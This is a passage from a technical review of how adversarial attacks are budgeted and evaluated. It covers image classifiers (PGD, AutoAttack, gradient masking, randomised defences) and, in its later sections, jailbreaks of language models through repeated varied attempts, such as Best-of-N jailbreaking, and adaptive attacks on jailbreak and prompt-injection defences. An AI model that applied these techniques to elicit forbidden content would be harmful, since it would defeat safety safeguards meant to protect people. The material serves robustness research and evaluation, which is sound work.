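FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, instead of the highest loss within the bound. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it moves the network's scores toward a wrong answer. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where they are useless. The last column counts forward and backward passes separately and is derived from the averages that Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) recorded after each attack in *Less is More?*. The total is roughly 9,700 passes for an image on which every attack fails, with over half of them in Square Attack.

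Croce and Hein used the package to re-test 49 deterministic networks from published defences. Its estimate of robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, its estimate was 0.03 points higher. The original evaluation of that network had used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or about 72,000 passes per image. Croce and Hein also re-tested nine randomised networks and got lower figures for all of them.

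On the network of Carmon and colleagues, estimated robust accuracy stayed nearly flat at about 62.3% over twenty restarts of PGD. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave 61.7% in one run and 61.5% with five restarts. Nine targeted runs lowered the estimate to 59.5%, and the full AutoAttack package lowered it by only another 0.01 points. Giving the extra runs different target classes lowered the estimate about ten times as much as giving them different starting points.

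AutoAttack can also overestimate robust accuracy. On a network with a discontinuous activation function, Square Attack left 20.4% accuracy with its usual 5,000 queries. When Croce and Hein ran it with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, it left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, less than half the 18.5% from the full AutoAttack package.

Melis and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to test which parts of the package are worth the compute they use. The table shows their results, with cumulative success rates, for one adversarially trained network and for a network with the same type of discontinuous defence.

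| After running | Adversarially trained: passes | Success | Discontinuous: passes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 196 | 28.6% | 142 | 64.3% |
| and Auto-PGD, targeted | 1,440 | 32.2% | 629 | 75.6% |
| and FAB | 3,290 | 32.2% | 1,267 | 75.6% |
| and Square Attack | 6,683 | 32.2% | 1,818 | 86.5% |

On the adversarially trained network, FAB and Square Attack took more than three quarters of the computation and found no new adversarial examples. On the other network, Square Attack added almost 11 points to the attack success rate. Melis and colleagues recommend using only the two Auto-PGD attacks for standard robust models, and the full set when someone suspects that a defence makes gradients unreliable. This saves a lot of computation, but the evaluator has to spot the gradient problem in advance. An evaluator who wants to publish a single number should probably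 run Square Attack anyway.

### Attacks compared at equal cost

Papers that introduce new attacks usually claim to beat older ones. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) argue that many of these claims rest on unequal budgets. Some attacks make one forward and one backward pass per step, while others restart internally or tune their own settings, so attacks with the same number of steps can differ several-fold in compute. They counted forward and backward passes through each network and stopped every attack after 2,000 per image, which for plain PGD means 1,000 steps. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks.

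Their score, which they call optimality, covers all perturbation sizes at once. For each image they record the smallest perturbation with which the attack succeeded, then plot robust accuracy against the size of the perturbation. Let A be the area under that curve. Let A* be the area for an ideal attack that takes the best result of all 102 implementations on every image. Write ρ for the accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ for the size at which the ideal attack has fooled the network on everything. Then

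optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

A score of 100% means the attack matched the best known result on every image, and 0% means it never succeeded within ε₀.

On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes (the ℓ1 norm), the original code for Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a widely used library, scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the default number of restarts, which is five in ART and one in the original. Auto-PGD works at a fixed perturbation size, so the benchmark runs it repeatedly at different sizes to find the smallest that works. With five restarts at each size, ART's version used up its passes through the model before the search could reach the smaller sizes. On ImageNet, under the ℓ∞ bound, the original scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. Those two versions had different default losses (cross-entropy in the original,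 DLR in the other). No attack that ranked first in any category used a fixed step size.

ART scored low because it was capped at 2,000 passes, spread over many perturbation sizes. With a larger cap or a single size, the same five restarts might well have helped, so the score does not show that restarts are bad. But a user who ran ART with its defaults under a tight cap would have judged networks to be much more robust than they were. In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise practitioners to audit an attack's code before relying on its result.

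A comparison at equal total steps can still be unfair if one attack's steps are divided among too many restarts. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) introduces SDM, a multi-stage attack, and reports that it beat its competitors at every total step count tested. Adding it to AutoAttack raised the average attack success rate by 1.18 points. *SDM* (2026) compares attacks at totals from 10 to 1,000 steps, and finds that Auto-PGD is weak at 20 steps or fewer and catches up only after 500. In that comparison, Auto-PGD's steps were split among five restarts for totals up to 100 and ten restarts above that, so at a total of 10 steps each run had only two. Auto-PGD spends its early steps exploring, so some of its weakness at small totals must come from the split rather than the method. A single run of 20 steps would have been a better test.

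Other work examines how to reduce the computation within each step. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) estimates that a 20- to 100-step PGD attack takes 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the image once. The network's internal activations change little from one step to the next, and some layers change less than others, so some of the work of recomputing every layer at every step is redundant. If attackers can do less computation on the layers that barely change, the number of steps no longer determines the total amount of computation.

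No single attack recipe seems to work best in every setting. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) split known attacks into losses, optimisers, restarts and other components, and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. Which attacks did best depended on the dataset, whether the network was adversarially trained, and the threat model, which in their study included how much computation an attack used.

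### A group of attacks for each budget

If the best attack varies, an evaluator can spread the budget over several. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to choose the mixture. They started from seven attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation, including a version of Auto-PGD adapted to that goal, with variants for restarts and target classes. They recorded each attack's progress every 10 passes, up to 1,000 per run, on 17 robust networks. Starting with no attacks, the algorithm repeatedly added the extension that gave the largest gain in optimality per extra pass. It stopped at totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, and each larger group of attacks contains the smaller one.

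Under the ℓ∞ bound, the 4,000-pass group consisted of one 800-pass run of the FMN attack and 3,200 passes of Auto-PGD, split between its two losses. In the 12,000-pass group, restarts took 8,700 passes. The first Auto-PGD run for each loss had 700 passes (350 steps) at every tier. Nearly all of the extra computation went to new starting points and another attack. Under the ℓ2 bound, which limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, the 12,000-pass group used 4,700 passes on target classes.

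Scionis and colleagues then compared the groups with AutoAttack on 13 networks that the algorithm had not used. The first three columns of figures give the number of these networks on which a group's robust accuracy at the usual bound was no higher than AutoAttack's.

| Bound | 4,000 passes | 8,000 passes | 12,000 passes | AutoAttack's average passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 219 to 3,682 |
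| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 372 to 7,006 |
| ℓ∞ | 4 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 192 to 6,691 |

At 12,000 passes, the groups' accuracy was lower than AutoAttack's by an average of 1.5 points under ℓ2 and 0.6 under ℓ1. Under ℓ∞, the norm most published defences target, AutoAttack's accuracy was lower by 0.2 points. Tripling the budget lowered the groups' accuracy by at most 0.6 points under ℓ∞, but by 3.2 points for one network under ℓ1.

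The number of passes in the last column varies because AutoAttack stops working on an image once it succeeds, so weak networks take fewer passes to test. The groups use all their passes on every image because each attack keeps looking for a smaller perturbation. AutoAttack therefore often needs fewer passes to test a single bound, but it would need a separate run for each perturbation size, while the groups give robust accuracy at every size. Measured by optimality over the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, the 12,000-pass groups matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞.

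Scionis and colleagues note that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so the groups of attacks drawn from it cannot fairly test defences that spoil gradients. The totals also exclude the passes spent choosing the groups.

### Dividing 1,000 gradient computations

Suppose an evaluator has a budget of 1,000 gradient computations per image, enough for one run of 1,000 steps, ten runs of 100 or a hundred runs of 10. Let p(T) be the chance that a run of T steps from a random start fools the network on a given image. By the restart formula, at least one of R runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p(T))ᴿ. The best division of the budget depends on how p(T) grows with T, as three hypothetical images show.

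| Image | p(10) | p(100) | p(1,000) | 1 × 1,000 | 10 × 100 | 100 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 3% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 26% | 18% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 18% | 63% |

On image A, a run needs more than 10 steps to reach the peak of the loss but is nearly there by 100. On image B the climb is slow, perhaps because the step is tiny, and only a run that uses all 1,000 steps reaches the peak. On image C a few starting points lead to misclassification almost at once and the rest never do, so the evaluator should try as many starts as possible. If p(T) is the chance that a run of T steps succeeds, the total chance of success over 1,000 steps is roughly 1,000 × p(T)/T while p(T) is small. The best run length therefore has the highest p(T)/T, and doubling the length of runs helps only if it more than doubles their chance of success.

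For adversarially trained image classifiers, the evidence favours about ten runs of 100 steps. On Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, ten such runs lowered accuracy further than one run of 1,000 steps. Runs of 10 steps are risky because it is hard to choose a good step size for them. With a bound of 8 and a step of 0.8, ten steps cover only half the allowed range, while a step large enough to cross the range quickly leaves few steps to refine the perturbation. Auto-PGD has the same problem, because in a 10-step run it reaches its second checkpoint at step 5 and then reviews the step size after every step.

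The ten runs can use different attacks. AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks amount to one untargeted run and nine targeted runs of 100 steps each, for a total of 1,000 gradient computations. On Carmon and colleagues' network, that mixture came within 0.01 points of the full AutoAttack result.

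## When does a flat curve mean the attack has failed rather than the model has held?

Dividing a budget into steps and restarts only helps if the gradient points toward the model's mistakes. If it does not, measured accuracy can stay level from ten steps to a thousand while the attack misses adversarial examples well within the perturbation bound. Researchers call this gradient masking. A robust model produces the same flat curve, so to tell the two apart, an evaluator has to change the attack or test it on a problem whose answer is already known.

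### A model with one input

In a simple example, a model takes a single number as input. The original value is 0, the attacker may change it to anything from −1 to 1, and the model answers wrongly above 0.9. If the loss rises steadily as the input increases, PGD with a step size of 0.1 reaches a wrong answer on the tenth step.

Now suppose the loss is flat from −1 to 0.85 and rises only beyond that point. The slope at 0 is zero, so PGD stays there even after a thousand steps. Doubling the number of steps, a common test of whether an attack has converged, would show no change. Random restarts can help, because 7.5% of starting points land where the loss rises. But on images, if ten pixel values each had to start in the right 7.5% of their range, fewer than one start in 100 billion would work.

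The loss can also be jagged. Suppose it rises overall from left to right but has a small ridge every 0.2. A run with steps of 0.01 climbs the nearest ridge within 20 steps and then stays near its top. A larger step can jump from one ridge to the next, so the step size matters far more than the number of steps.

In all three versions the model makes the same mistakes. Masking changes only the estimate A, which stays far above the true robust accuracy R. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, just as ridges can be high or low. Masking can also occur without an obviously broken component. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in fully differentiable networks, which have no step such as JPEG compression to interrupt the gradient.

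### Logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed a training penalty that pushes a network to give similar logits to pairs of images, such as a photograph and its adversarial version. They reported that it raised accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two variants that take less compute and need no adversarial examples in training. Clean logit pairing matches the logits of pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing keeps all logits small.

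In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained networks with logit pairing and searched over attack step sizes and numbers of steps before adding restarts. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images when the attack can change each pixel by up to 76.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. The small step is 2.55 and the large one is 50.

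| Training method | 40 small steps, 1 run | 200 large steps, 1 run | 200 large steps, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The strongest attack took two million steps per image, 50,000 times as many as the weakest. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points for the adversarially trained network and by 65.6 for the one trained with logit squeezing. Almost half of the second drop came from a single run with more and larger steps.

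On CIFAR-10, a longer attack reversed the ranking of two defences. With a perturbation bound of 16, logit squeezing kept 27.0% accuracy against ten steps of PGD, while an adversarially trained network kept 16.0%. After 100 runs of 400 larger steps, logit squeezing kept only 1.7% and the adversarially trained network 6.7%.

Mosbach and colleagues also trained a network with clean logit pairing and plotted the final loss of 10,000 runs on individual MNIST images. On some images, runs reached a high loss only from a good starting point. Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the final losses on their networks formed one narrow cluster. Widely scattered losses therefore suggest that a handful of restarts is too few.

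Pairing images with their adversarial versions did better than the two variants that take less computation, but much less well than Kannan and colleagues had claimed. On MNIST it kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, 0.9 points above full adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues had also released a network for Tiny ImageNet, whose accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the remaining gains were real or came from the distorted loss.

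### Changing the attack

Ten thousand restarts exposed the weakness of logit squeezing, but few evaluators have the compute to run that many, and on a harder loss surface even ten thousand might find no adversarial examples. An adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence, is often a better use of effort.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-evaluated thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. Almost all of the original papers had already tried an adaptive attack. The new attacks still substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences, in most cases to that of an undefended or baseline model. They used only known tools and were simpler than the attacks in the original papers, but no single strategy would have worked on every defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of evaluation cannot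 be fully automated.

In a later case, improving the attack lowered accuracy more than running it longer, though the comparison is rough. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a classifier that adds random noise to several copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of its layers. AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, while attacks adapted to the defence left 11.3% and 13.8%. The biggest improvement on CIFAR-10, from 54.0% accuracy to 32.6%, came from building the adversarial examples on a copy of the model without the step that masked the gradients, then testing them on the real one. Increasing a second adapted attack from 100 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy only from 15.3% to 13.8%.

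These figures come from 100 images, with standard deviations of about two to three points on CIFAR-10. The adapted attacks also needed a lot of compute, because they averaged up to 100 gradient computations per step. Even so, the tenfold increase in steps would have done little without the change of attack.

Falling accuracy can also mislead if the attack violates the threat model. In the first version of that evaluation, a bug let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted bound, which the defence's inventor discovered. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final adversarial examples and checking them against the original defence with a separate program.

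Researchers who evaluate language models have had the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 recent defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, though most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Many of those papers had reused a fixed list of old attacks, and some had run general-purpose attacks with little compute. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

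Unlike the work on the image classifier, this study does not show how much of the increase in success rate came from adapting the attack and how much from a larger budget. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of compute because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, not how much compute that would take. Their results do show that a near-zero success rate from a fixed list is poor evidence of robustness.

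Gradient attacks also measure robustness less reliably in language models than in image models, because text consists of separate tokens and an attacker cannot make the small continuous changes that PGD makes to pixels. On the model Qwen3-4B, Ehghaghi and colleagues measured a 36% success rate for a gradient attack after ten steps. Two attacks that used no gradients succeeded on 86% and 98% of requests, with far less computation. A version of the model with extra safety training looked less robust under the gradient attack, which succeeded on 67% of requests, but more robust under the other two, which succeeded on 83% and 75%. This gradient attack normally runs for 500 steps, so its low score after ten may partly reflect an early stop. Either way, a low, flat curve from a gradient attack is weak evidence of how a language model would fare against other methods.

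### Checks that expose a false plateau

Carlini and colleagues list several simple tests that an attack on a classifier should pass. All rely on a comparison whose result the evaluator knows in advance.

Gradient attacks should beat gradient-free ones, on individual images as well as on average, because an attacker with the gradient has strictly more information. If a gradient-free attack fools the model on many images where PGD failed, the gradients are probably misleading. In Mosbach and colleagues' experiments, a gradient-free attack reduced the logit-squeezed MNIST network's accuracy to 54.1%, while the default PGD reduced it only to 70.6%. The gradient-free attack also did better on the adversarially trained network, but the gap was small (92.9% accuracy against 95.2%), so a small gap may mean only that the PGD attack was too short.

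An attack can pass this check and still overestimate robustness. On the same network, one run of PGD with better settings left accuracy at 39.0%, well below the gradient-free result, so the attack would have passed. Another 9,999 runs lowered accuracy to 5.0%. Gradient-free attacks can also fail, and Carlini and colleagues warn that they do especially badly against randomised models.

Success should also rise as the perturbation bound grows, since every change allowed under a small bound is allowed under a larger one. If success falls, the attack is faulty. At very large bounds, success should reach 100%, because an attacker with no bound could replace the image with one from another class. Even with a bound of half the range of pixel values, any image can be turned solid grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing.

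*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballots, let the attacker change each pixel by the full range of 255 in its strongest setting. Robust accuracy should then have been 0%, but one iterative attack left it at 16% on one network. The study attributed the attack's failure to gradient masking under the cross-entropy loss and refined Auto-PGD to get around it.

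Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such checks into six automatic warnings. A warning is triggered, for example, if the gradient is zero, if the loss varies by 10% or more among points very close to the image, if the loss is still improving near the end of a run, or if an attack with no bound on the perturbation fails. They tested the warnings on published evaluations already known to be wrong and on two sound ones. Every flawed evaluation triggered at least one warning, and the sound ones triggered none.

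Different warnings also need different fixes. One defence had 48% robust accuracy after ten PGD steps, but the attack was still improving when it stopped. Accuracy fell to 0% with 100 steps, so the original attack was too short. A network with a discontinuous activation function had 67% robust accuracy in its original evaluation, but its loss fluctuated sharply around the images. The evaluators cut the accuracy to 9% by averaging the loss over 2,000 nearby points, running more steps and keeping the best image from each run.

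The unbounded-attack check is harder to interpret for models that have withstood many attacks. Pintor and colleagues ran it on six published robust networks, and it raised an alarm on all of them. On Carmon and colleagues' network, the unbounded attack failed on three or four of ten images, depending on the loss. Pintor and colleagues concluded that these evaluations were unreliable. That seems too strong for ten images per network, and a run that gets stuck far from the original image may be weak evidence of what happens within a bound of 8. The alarm is still a reason to try another loss.

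A more direct test plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) modifies a defended classifier so that every test image has at least one adversarial example within the bound, then runs the original attack on it. A sound attack should succeed every time. For one published defence, the original attack found an adversarial example on only 4% of images. Zhang and colleagues applied the test to the evaluation of the noisy multi-resolution classifier, and the attack passed on only 60% of images. Failure means the attack is at fault, because the modified model is known to be vulnerable. Passing is weaker evidence, because some poor attacks also pass.

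### When the model itself is random

A model that draws fresh random noise on every call can produce a false plateau. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss of their noisy classifier around an image and found a surface covered in spikes, which mostly disappeared when they fixed the noise. The same randomness can cause the opposite error, because pooled accuracy falls with extra calls even if the attack does not improve, as the resubmission test on randomised smoothing showed.

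Suppose a model gives a wrong answer on 2% of calls for every image, altered or not. The attack achieves nothing, yet pooled accuracy after 50 restarts is about 36%. Checking the answer after each step of ten 100-step runs takes 1,000 calls and brings the reported accuracy to practically zero. The curve falls smoothly as the budget grows, as it would for a deterministic model with rare adversarial examples. A simple control is to submit the unaltered image the same number of times. If accuracy falls just as far, the search has contributed nothing.

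The next table shows how the scoring rule changes the verdict on three altered images, each submitted to a random model.

| Chance of a wrong answer per call | Chance of at least one error in 50 calls | Average accuracy | Majority vote over many calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 98% | correct |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 70% | correct |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 10% | wrong |

Pooling treats the second and third images alike and counts the first as fooled most of the time, so the result is not comparable with the pooled accuracy of a deterministic model.

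The first remedy is the one Goodfellow suggested, to score each altered input by its average result. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, do this for a defence that picks one of M networks at random for each input. If it picks network i with probability αᵢ, the accuracy on an input x with label y is

L(x, y) = Σᵢ αᵢ · 1[fᵢ(x) = y]

If a model chooses at random between two equally likely networks, an altered image that fools only one of them scores 50%, not 0%. When the noise has too many possible values to list, the evaluator has to estimate the average score from repeated calls to the model. Those calls should be made after the attack has chosen its final image. If the attacker tries many candidates and keeps the one on which the model did worst, the errors recorded during the attack are partly due to chance.

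Averaging also helps the search. Expectation over transformation, a standard method, computes the gradient for several random draws at each step and follows the mean. On the noisy multi-resolution classifier, Zhang and colleagues found that the method needed many draws, but that results did not improve consistently beyond 100. Using many draws multiplies the compute needed for every step.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that the averaged gradient can still lead to a false plateau when a model chooses at random among linear classifiers. Suppose an attacker can move a point by a distance of 1 in a plane. One classifier errs if the point moves 0.8 to the right, the other if it moves 0.8 upward. Following the average gradient moves the point diagonally, only 0.71 in each direction, and fools neither. Moving straight right fools the first classifier and halves average accuracy. Their attack therefore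 targets the networks one at a time. A random pair of networks that had appeared about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network under the averaged attack was less robust than that network under theirs.

The second remedy is to measure how often the model errs on an altered image instead of recording single mistakes. In the 2% example, an evaluator might submit the final altered image 100 times. Four errors would be unremarkable, since a model with a 2% error rate makes four or more about 14% of the time. Ten or more errors would happen by chance in fewer than one in 20,000 such sets of 100, so they would show that the alteration had made the model worse. With 1,000 test images, the evaluator needs a stricter threshold, because a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about ten of them.

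If the system answers by majority vote, the evaluation needs to check whether the wrong class is truly the most likely one. Randomised smoothing does this with a statistical test on the two most frequent classes. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* takes the majority of 100 draws. It reports that averaged gradients gave no stronger attack than ordinary PGD, that accuracy was stable under 1,000 steps and ten restarts, and that a gradient-free attack did worse than the gradient attacks. These results make gradient masking less likely for this defence, though none comes from an attack designed specifically for it.

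Fixing a defence's random draws helps to show how the randomness affects an attack. If the attack still fails, it has some other fault. Lucas and colleagues made three randomised defences deterministic and found that most of the robustness remained. For a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), accuracy under Auto-PGD was 88% with fresh noise, 83% when the defence alternated between two fixed noise patterns and 67% with one. They read this as evidence that the noise removal, not the randomness, provides most of the protection. Some of the drop in accuracy may also occur because an attacker who knows the exact noise has an easier target.

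*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that others have since found the robustness of this type of defence to be over-estimated, with one estimate at 45.83%, and notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in these tests. Until they agree, a robustness figure for a randomised model means little unless the evaluator also states the scoring rule and the number of draws.

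## How does attack success on language models grow with the number of attempts?

Repeating a harmful request with small random changes each time greatly raises the chance that a language model will answer it. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured this on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the test requests when asked once in plain words. That rose to 41% after 100 varied attempts at each request and 78% after 10,000. Newer models have since replaced every model in the study, but attack success grows similarly on some of their successors.

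### What one attempt consists of

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token, but even then its answers can vary. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature 0. Repeated answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. One failed attempt therefore doesn't show that the same prompt will always fail against a language model, as it would for an input to a deterministic classifier.

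Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, split an attempt into three steps. The attacker draws one version of the request, the model draws a response, and a judge marks the response 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. If there are K requests and sᵢⱼ is the mark for attempt j at request i, then

ASR@N = E[ (1/K) Σᵢ max { sᵢⱼ : j = 1, …, N } ]

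E is the average over the randomness in all three steps. This is the pooling rule for classifiers, stated in terms of attack success instead of robustness.

For classifiers, the pooled figure cannot fall below true robust accuracy, but nobody knows of a similar limit for a model that samples its answers. If every request has even a tiny chance of getting a harmful answer, ASR@N will approach 100% as N grows. Hughes and colleagues suspect that repeated attempts may eventually succeed on any request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues also measured repeated sampling in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), but they caution that their results do not establish a nonzero chance of a harmful answer for every request.

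### Ten thousand attempts at 159 requests

Hughes and colleagues used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. For each request, a program made a random variation that a person could still read, sent it to the model at temperature 1, and passed the response to a judge (GPT-4o with a grading prompt). It repeated this until the judge flagged a response or 10,000 attempts had failed. Unlike the steps of PGD, the attempts did not build on one another. People then read every flagged response and counted it as a success if it gave information relevant to the request, even if incomplete.

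Repeating the whole experiment many times would have cost too much, so the team resampled the recorded outcomes into 100 artificial series and averaged them. The published curves therefore show expected success after N attempts, not the course of a single attack.

GPT-4o answered 50% of the requests within 100 attempts and 89% within 10,000. All eight text models answered at least half, including a Llama model with a published defence called circuit breakers, which answered 52%. A Llama model without the defence answered 94%. For comparison, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier lost about four points of accuracy when Mosbach attacked it from 1,000 random starts.

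On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of all successes came in the first 100 attempts, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models. A test that stopped at 100 attempts would have missed more than two thirds of the successes on the Gemini models.

The same requests tended to be hard for different models. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each needed, and the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations between 0.6 and 0.8. Correlations with the model that used circuit breakers were lower, at 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that this defence protects against different requests than ordinary safety training does.

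### The power-law fit

When Hughes and colleagues plotted −log(ASR) against the number of attempts, with both axes on logarithmic scales, the points for most models lay close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot is a power law:

−log(ASR) = a · N⁻ᵇ

The logarithm is natural. The constant a sets the starting point, since ASR after one attempt would be e⁻ᵃ, and b sets how fast success grows. Every tenfold increase in N divides −log(ASR) by the same amount, 10ᵇ.

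The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are enough for a worked example. An ASR of 41% gives −log(ASR) = 0.89, and 78% gives 0.25. The quantity shrank by a factor of 3.6 while N grew a hundredfold, or by about 1.9 for each tenfold increase. That gives b ≈ 0.28 and a ≈ 3.2, and the curve through both points is:

| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(ASR) | 3.20 | 1.69 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
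| ASR | 4% | 18% | 41% | 62% | 78% |

Only the values at 100 and 10,000 attempts were measured. The value at 1 is the least certain, because the team left the first five data points out of its fits. The last tenfold increase in attempts still adds 16 percentage points, so the curve has no plateau where an evaluator could reasonably stop. But it takes 9,000 extra attempts per request, whereas the first tenfold increase adds 14 points with nine.

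Hughes and colleagues found that the slope *b* was similar for many models, while *a* varied widely. Feng and colleagues report that the slope varies substantially across combinations of attack, model and judge. The two findings are compatible because Hughes and colleagues used the same kind of attack and the same judge throughout.

Success on GPT-4o grew somewhat faster than the fitted line at large N. The formula describes the growth but does not explain it. The leading explanation is that requests differ in their per-attempt success probability. Whether the formula can forecast the success of larger attacks is a separate question.

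### Varied requests and plain repetition

Some of this growth would happen even if the attacker kept sending the same words. To measure how much, Hughes and colleagues sent each unaltered request 500 times at temperature 1. Varied requests did much better. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, they succeeded on 24% of the test list after 500 attempts, 3.5 times the rate for unaltered requests, which implies a rate of about 7% for those. Varied requests also had a steeper curve on every model tested, so their lead grew with N.

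The published figures for the other two models at 500 attempts are 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they look swapped. The curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the table above passes through 57% at 500 attempts, and the same calculation for GPT-4o gives 69%. With variation, the two rates were 22 and 3.5 times those for plain repetition.

To separate the effect of random changes to the request from that of randomness in the model's answers, the team repeated the attack at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from the answers. The success rate fell by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the smallest and largest drops among the text models. For most models, random changes to the request accounted for most of the attack's success.

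Repeating the same request can still be enough against an older model. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. None succeeded with one response per request. They then sampled 100 responses per request at temperature 0.8, the default in the software they used. One author read these informally and found at least one harmful answer for about 42% of the requests.

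An attacker can also reduce the number of attempts by starting from a better prompt. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random variations with another known jailbreak, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274.

### One success and a reliable attack

ASR@N counts a request as broken after a single success, so it doesn't measure how reliably the successful prompt works. Hughes and colleagues re-ran successful prompts 100 times each at temperature 1. They report a repeat success rate of about 20% in their overview, but 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio in their detailed results. Among the text models, the rate ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, most prompts either nearly always worked or nearly always failed.

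Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness instead of finding dependable wordings. That seems right, but the repeat rates show that wording also matters. Let q be the chance that one particular wording gets a harmful answer. If every wording of a request had a q of 1%, successful prompts would succeed again 1% of the time. If one wording in 30 had a q of 30% and the others had a q of 0, a random attempt would still succeed 1% of the time, but successful prompts would succeed again 30% of the time. The expected repeat rate is the average of q² divided by the average of q. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 59% of requests withstood the first 100 attempts, so most of the varied attempts at those requests must have had a chance of success far below 46%, which means the attack was finding unusually effective wordings as well as benefiting from chance.

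How much failed attempts matter depends on what the attacker wants. If a wording works 30% of the time and attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten tries 97% of the time, but it will succeed in all ten only about six times in a million. Someone who needs one set of instructions can ignore the failures, but they are a problem for someone who wants an AI agent to carry out a long series of harmful steps.

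The judge can be unreliable too. Monteuuis and colleagues counted a jailbreak only if the judge returned a harmful verdict every time it was asked. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they tested. At a judge temperature of 0, ten verdicts gave the same ASR as one, so the judge's randomness caused the whole drop. For one attack, the ten-verdict ASR was 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1, so a reader who doesn't know the temperature could misjudge the ASR by 54 points. But some of these comparisons used only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict could move a result by ten points.

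### How judge errors accumulate

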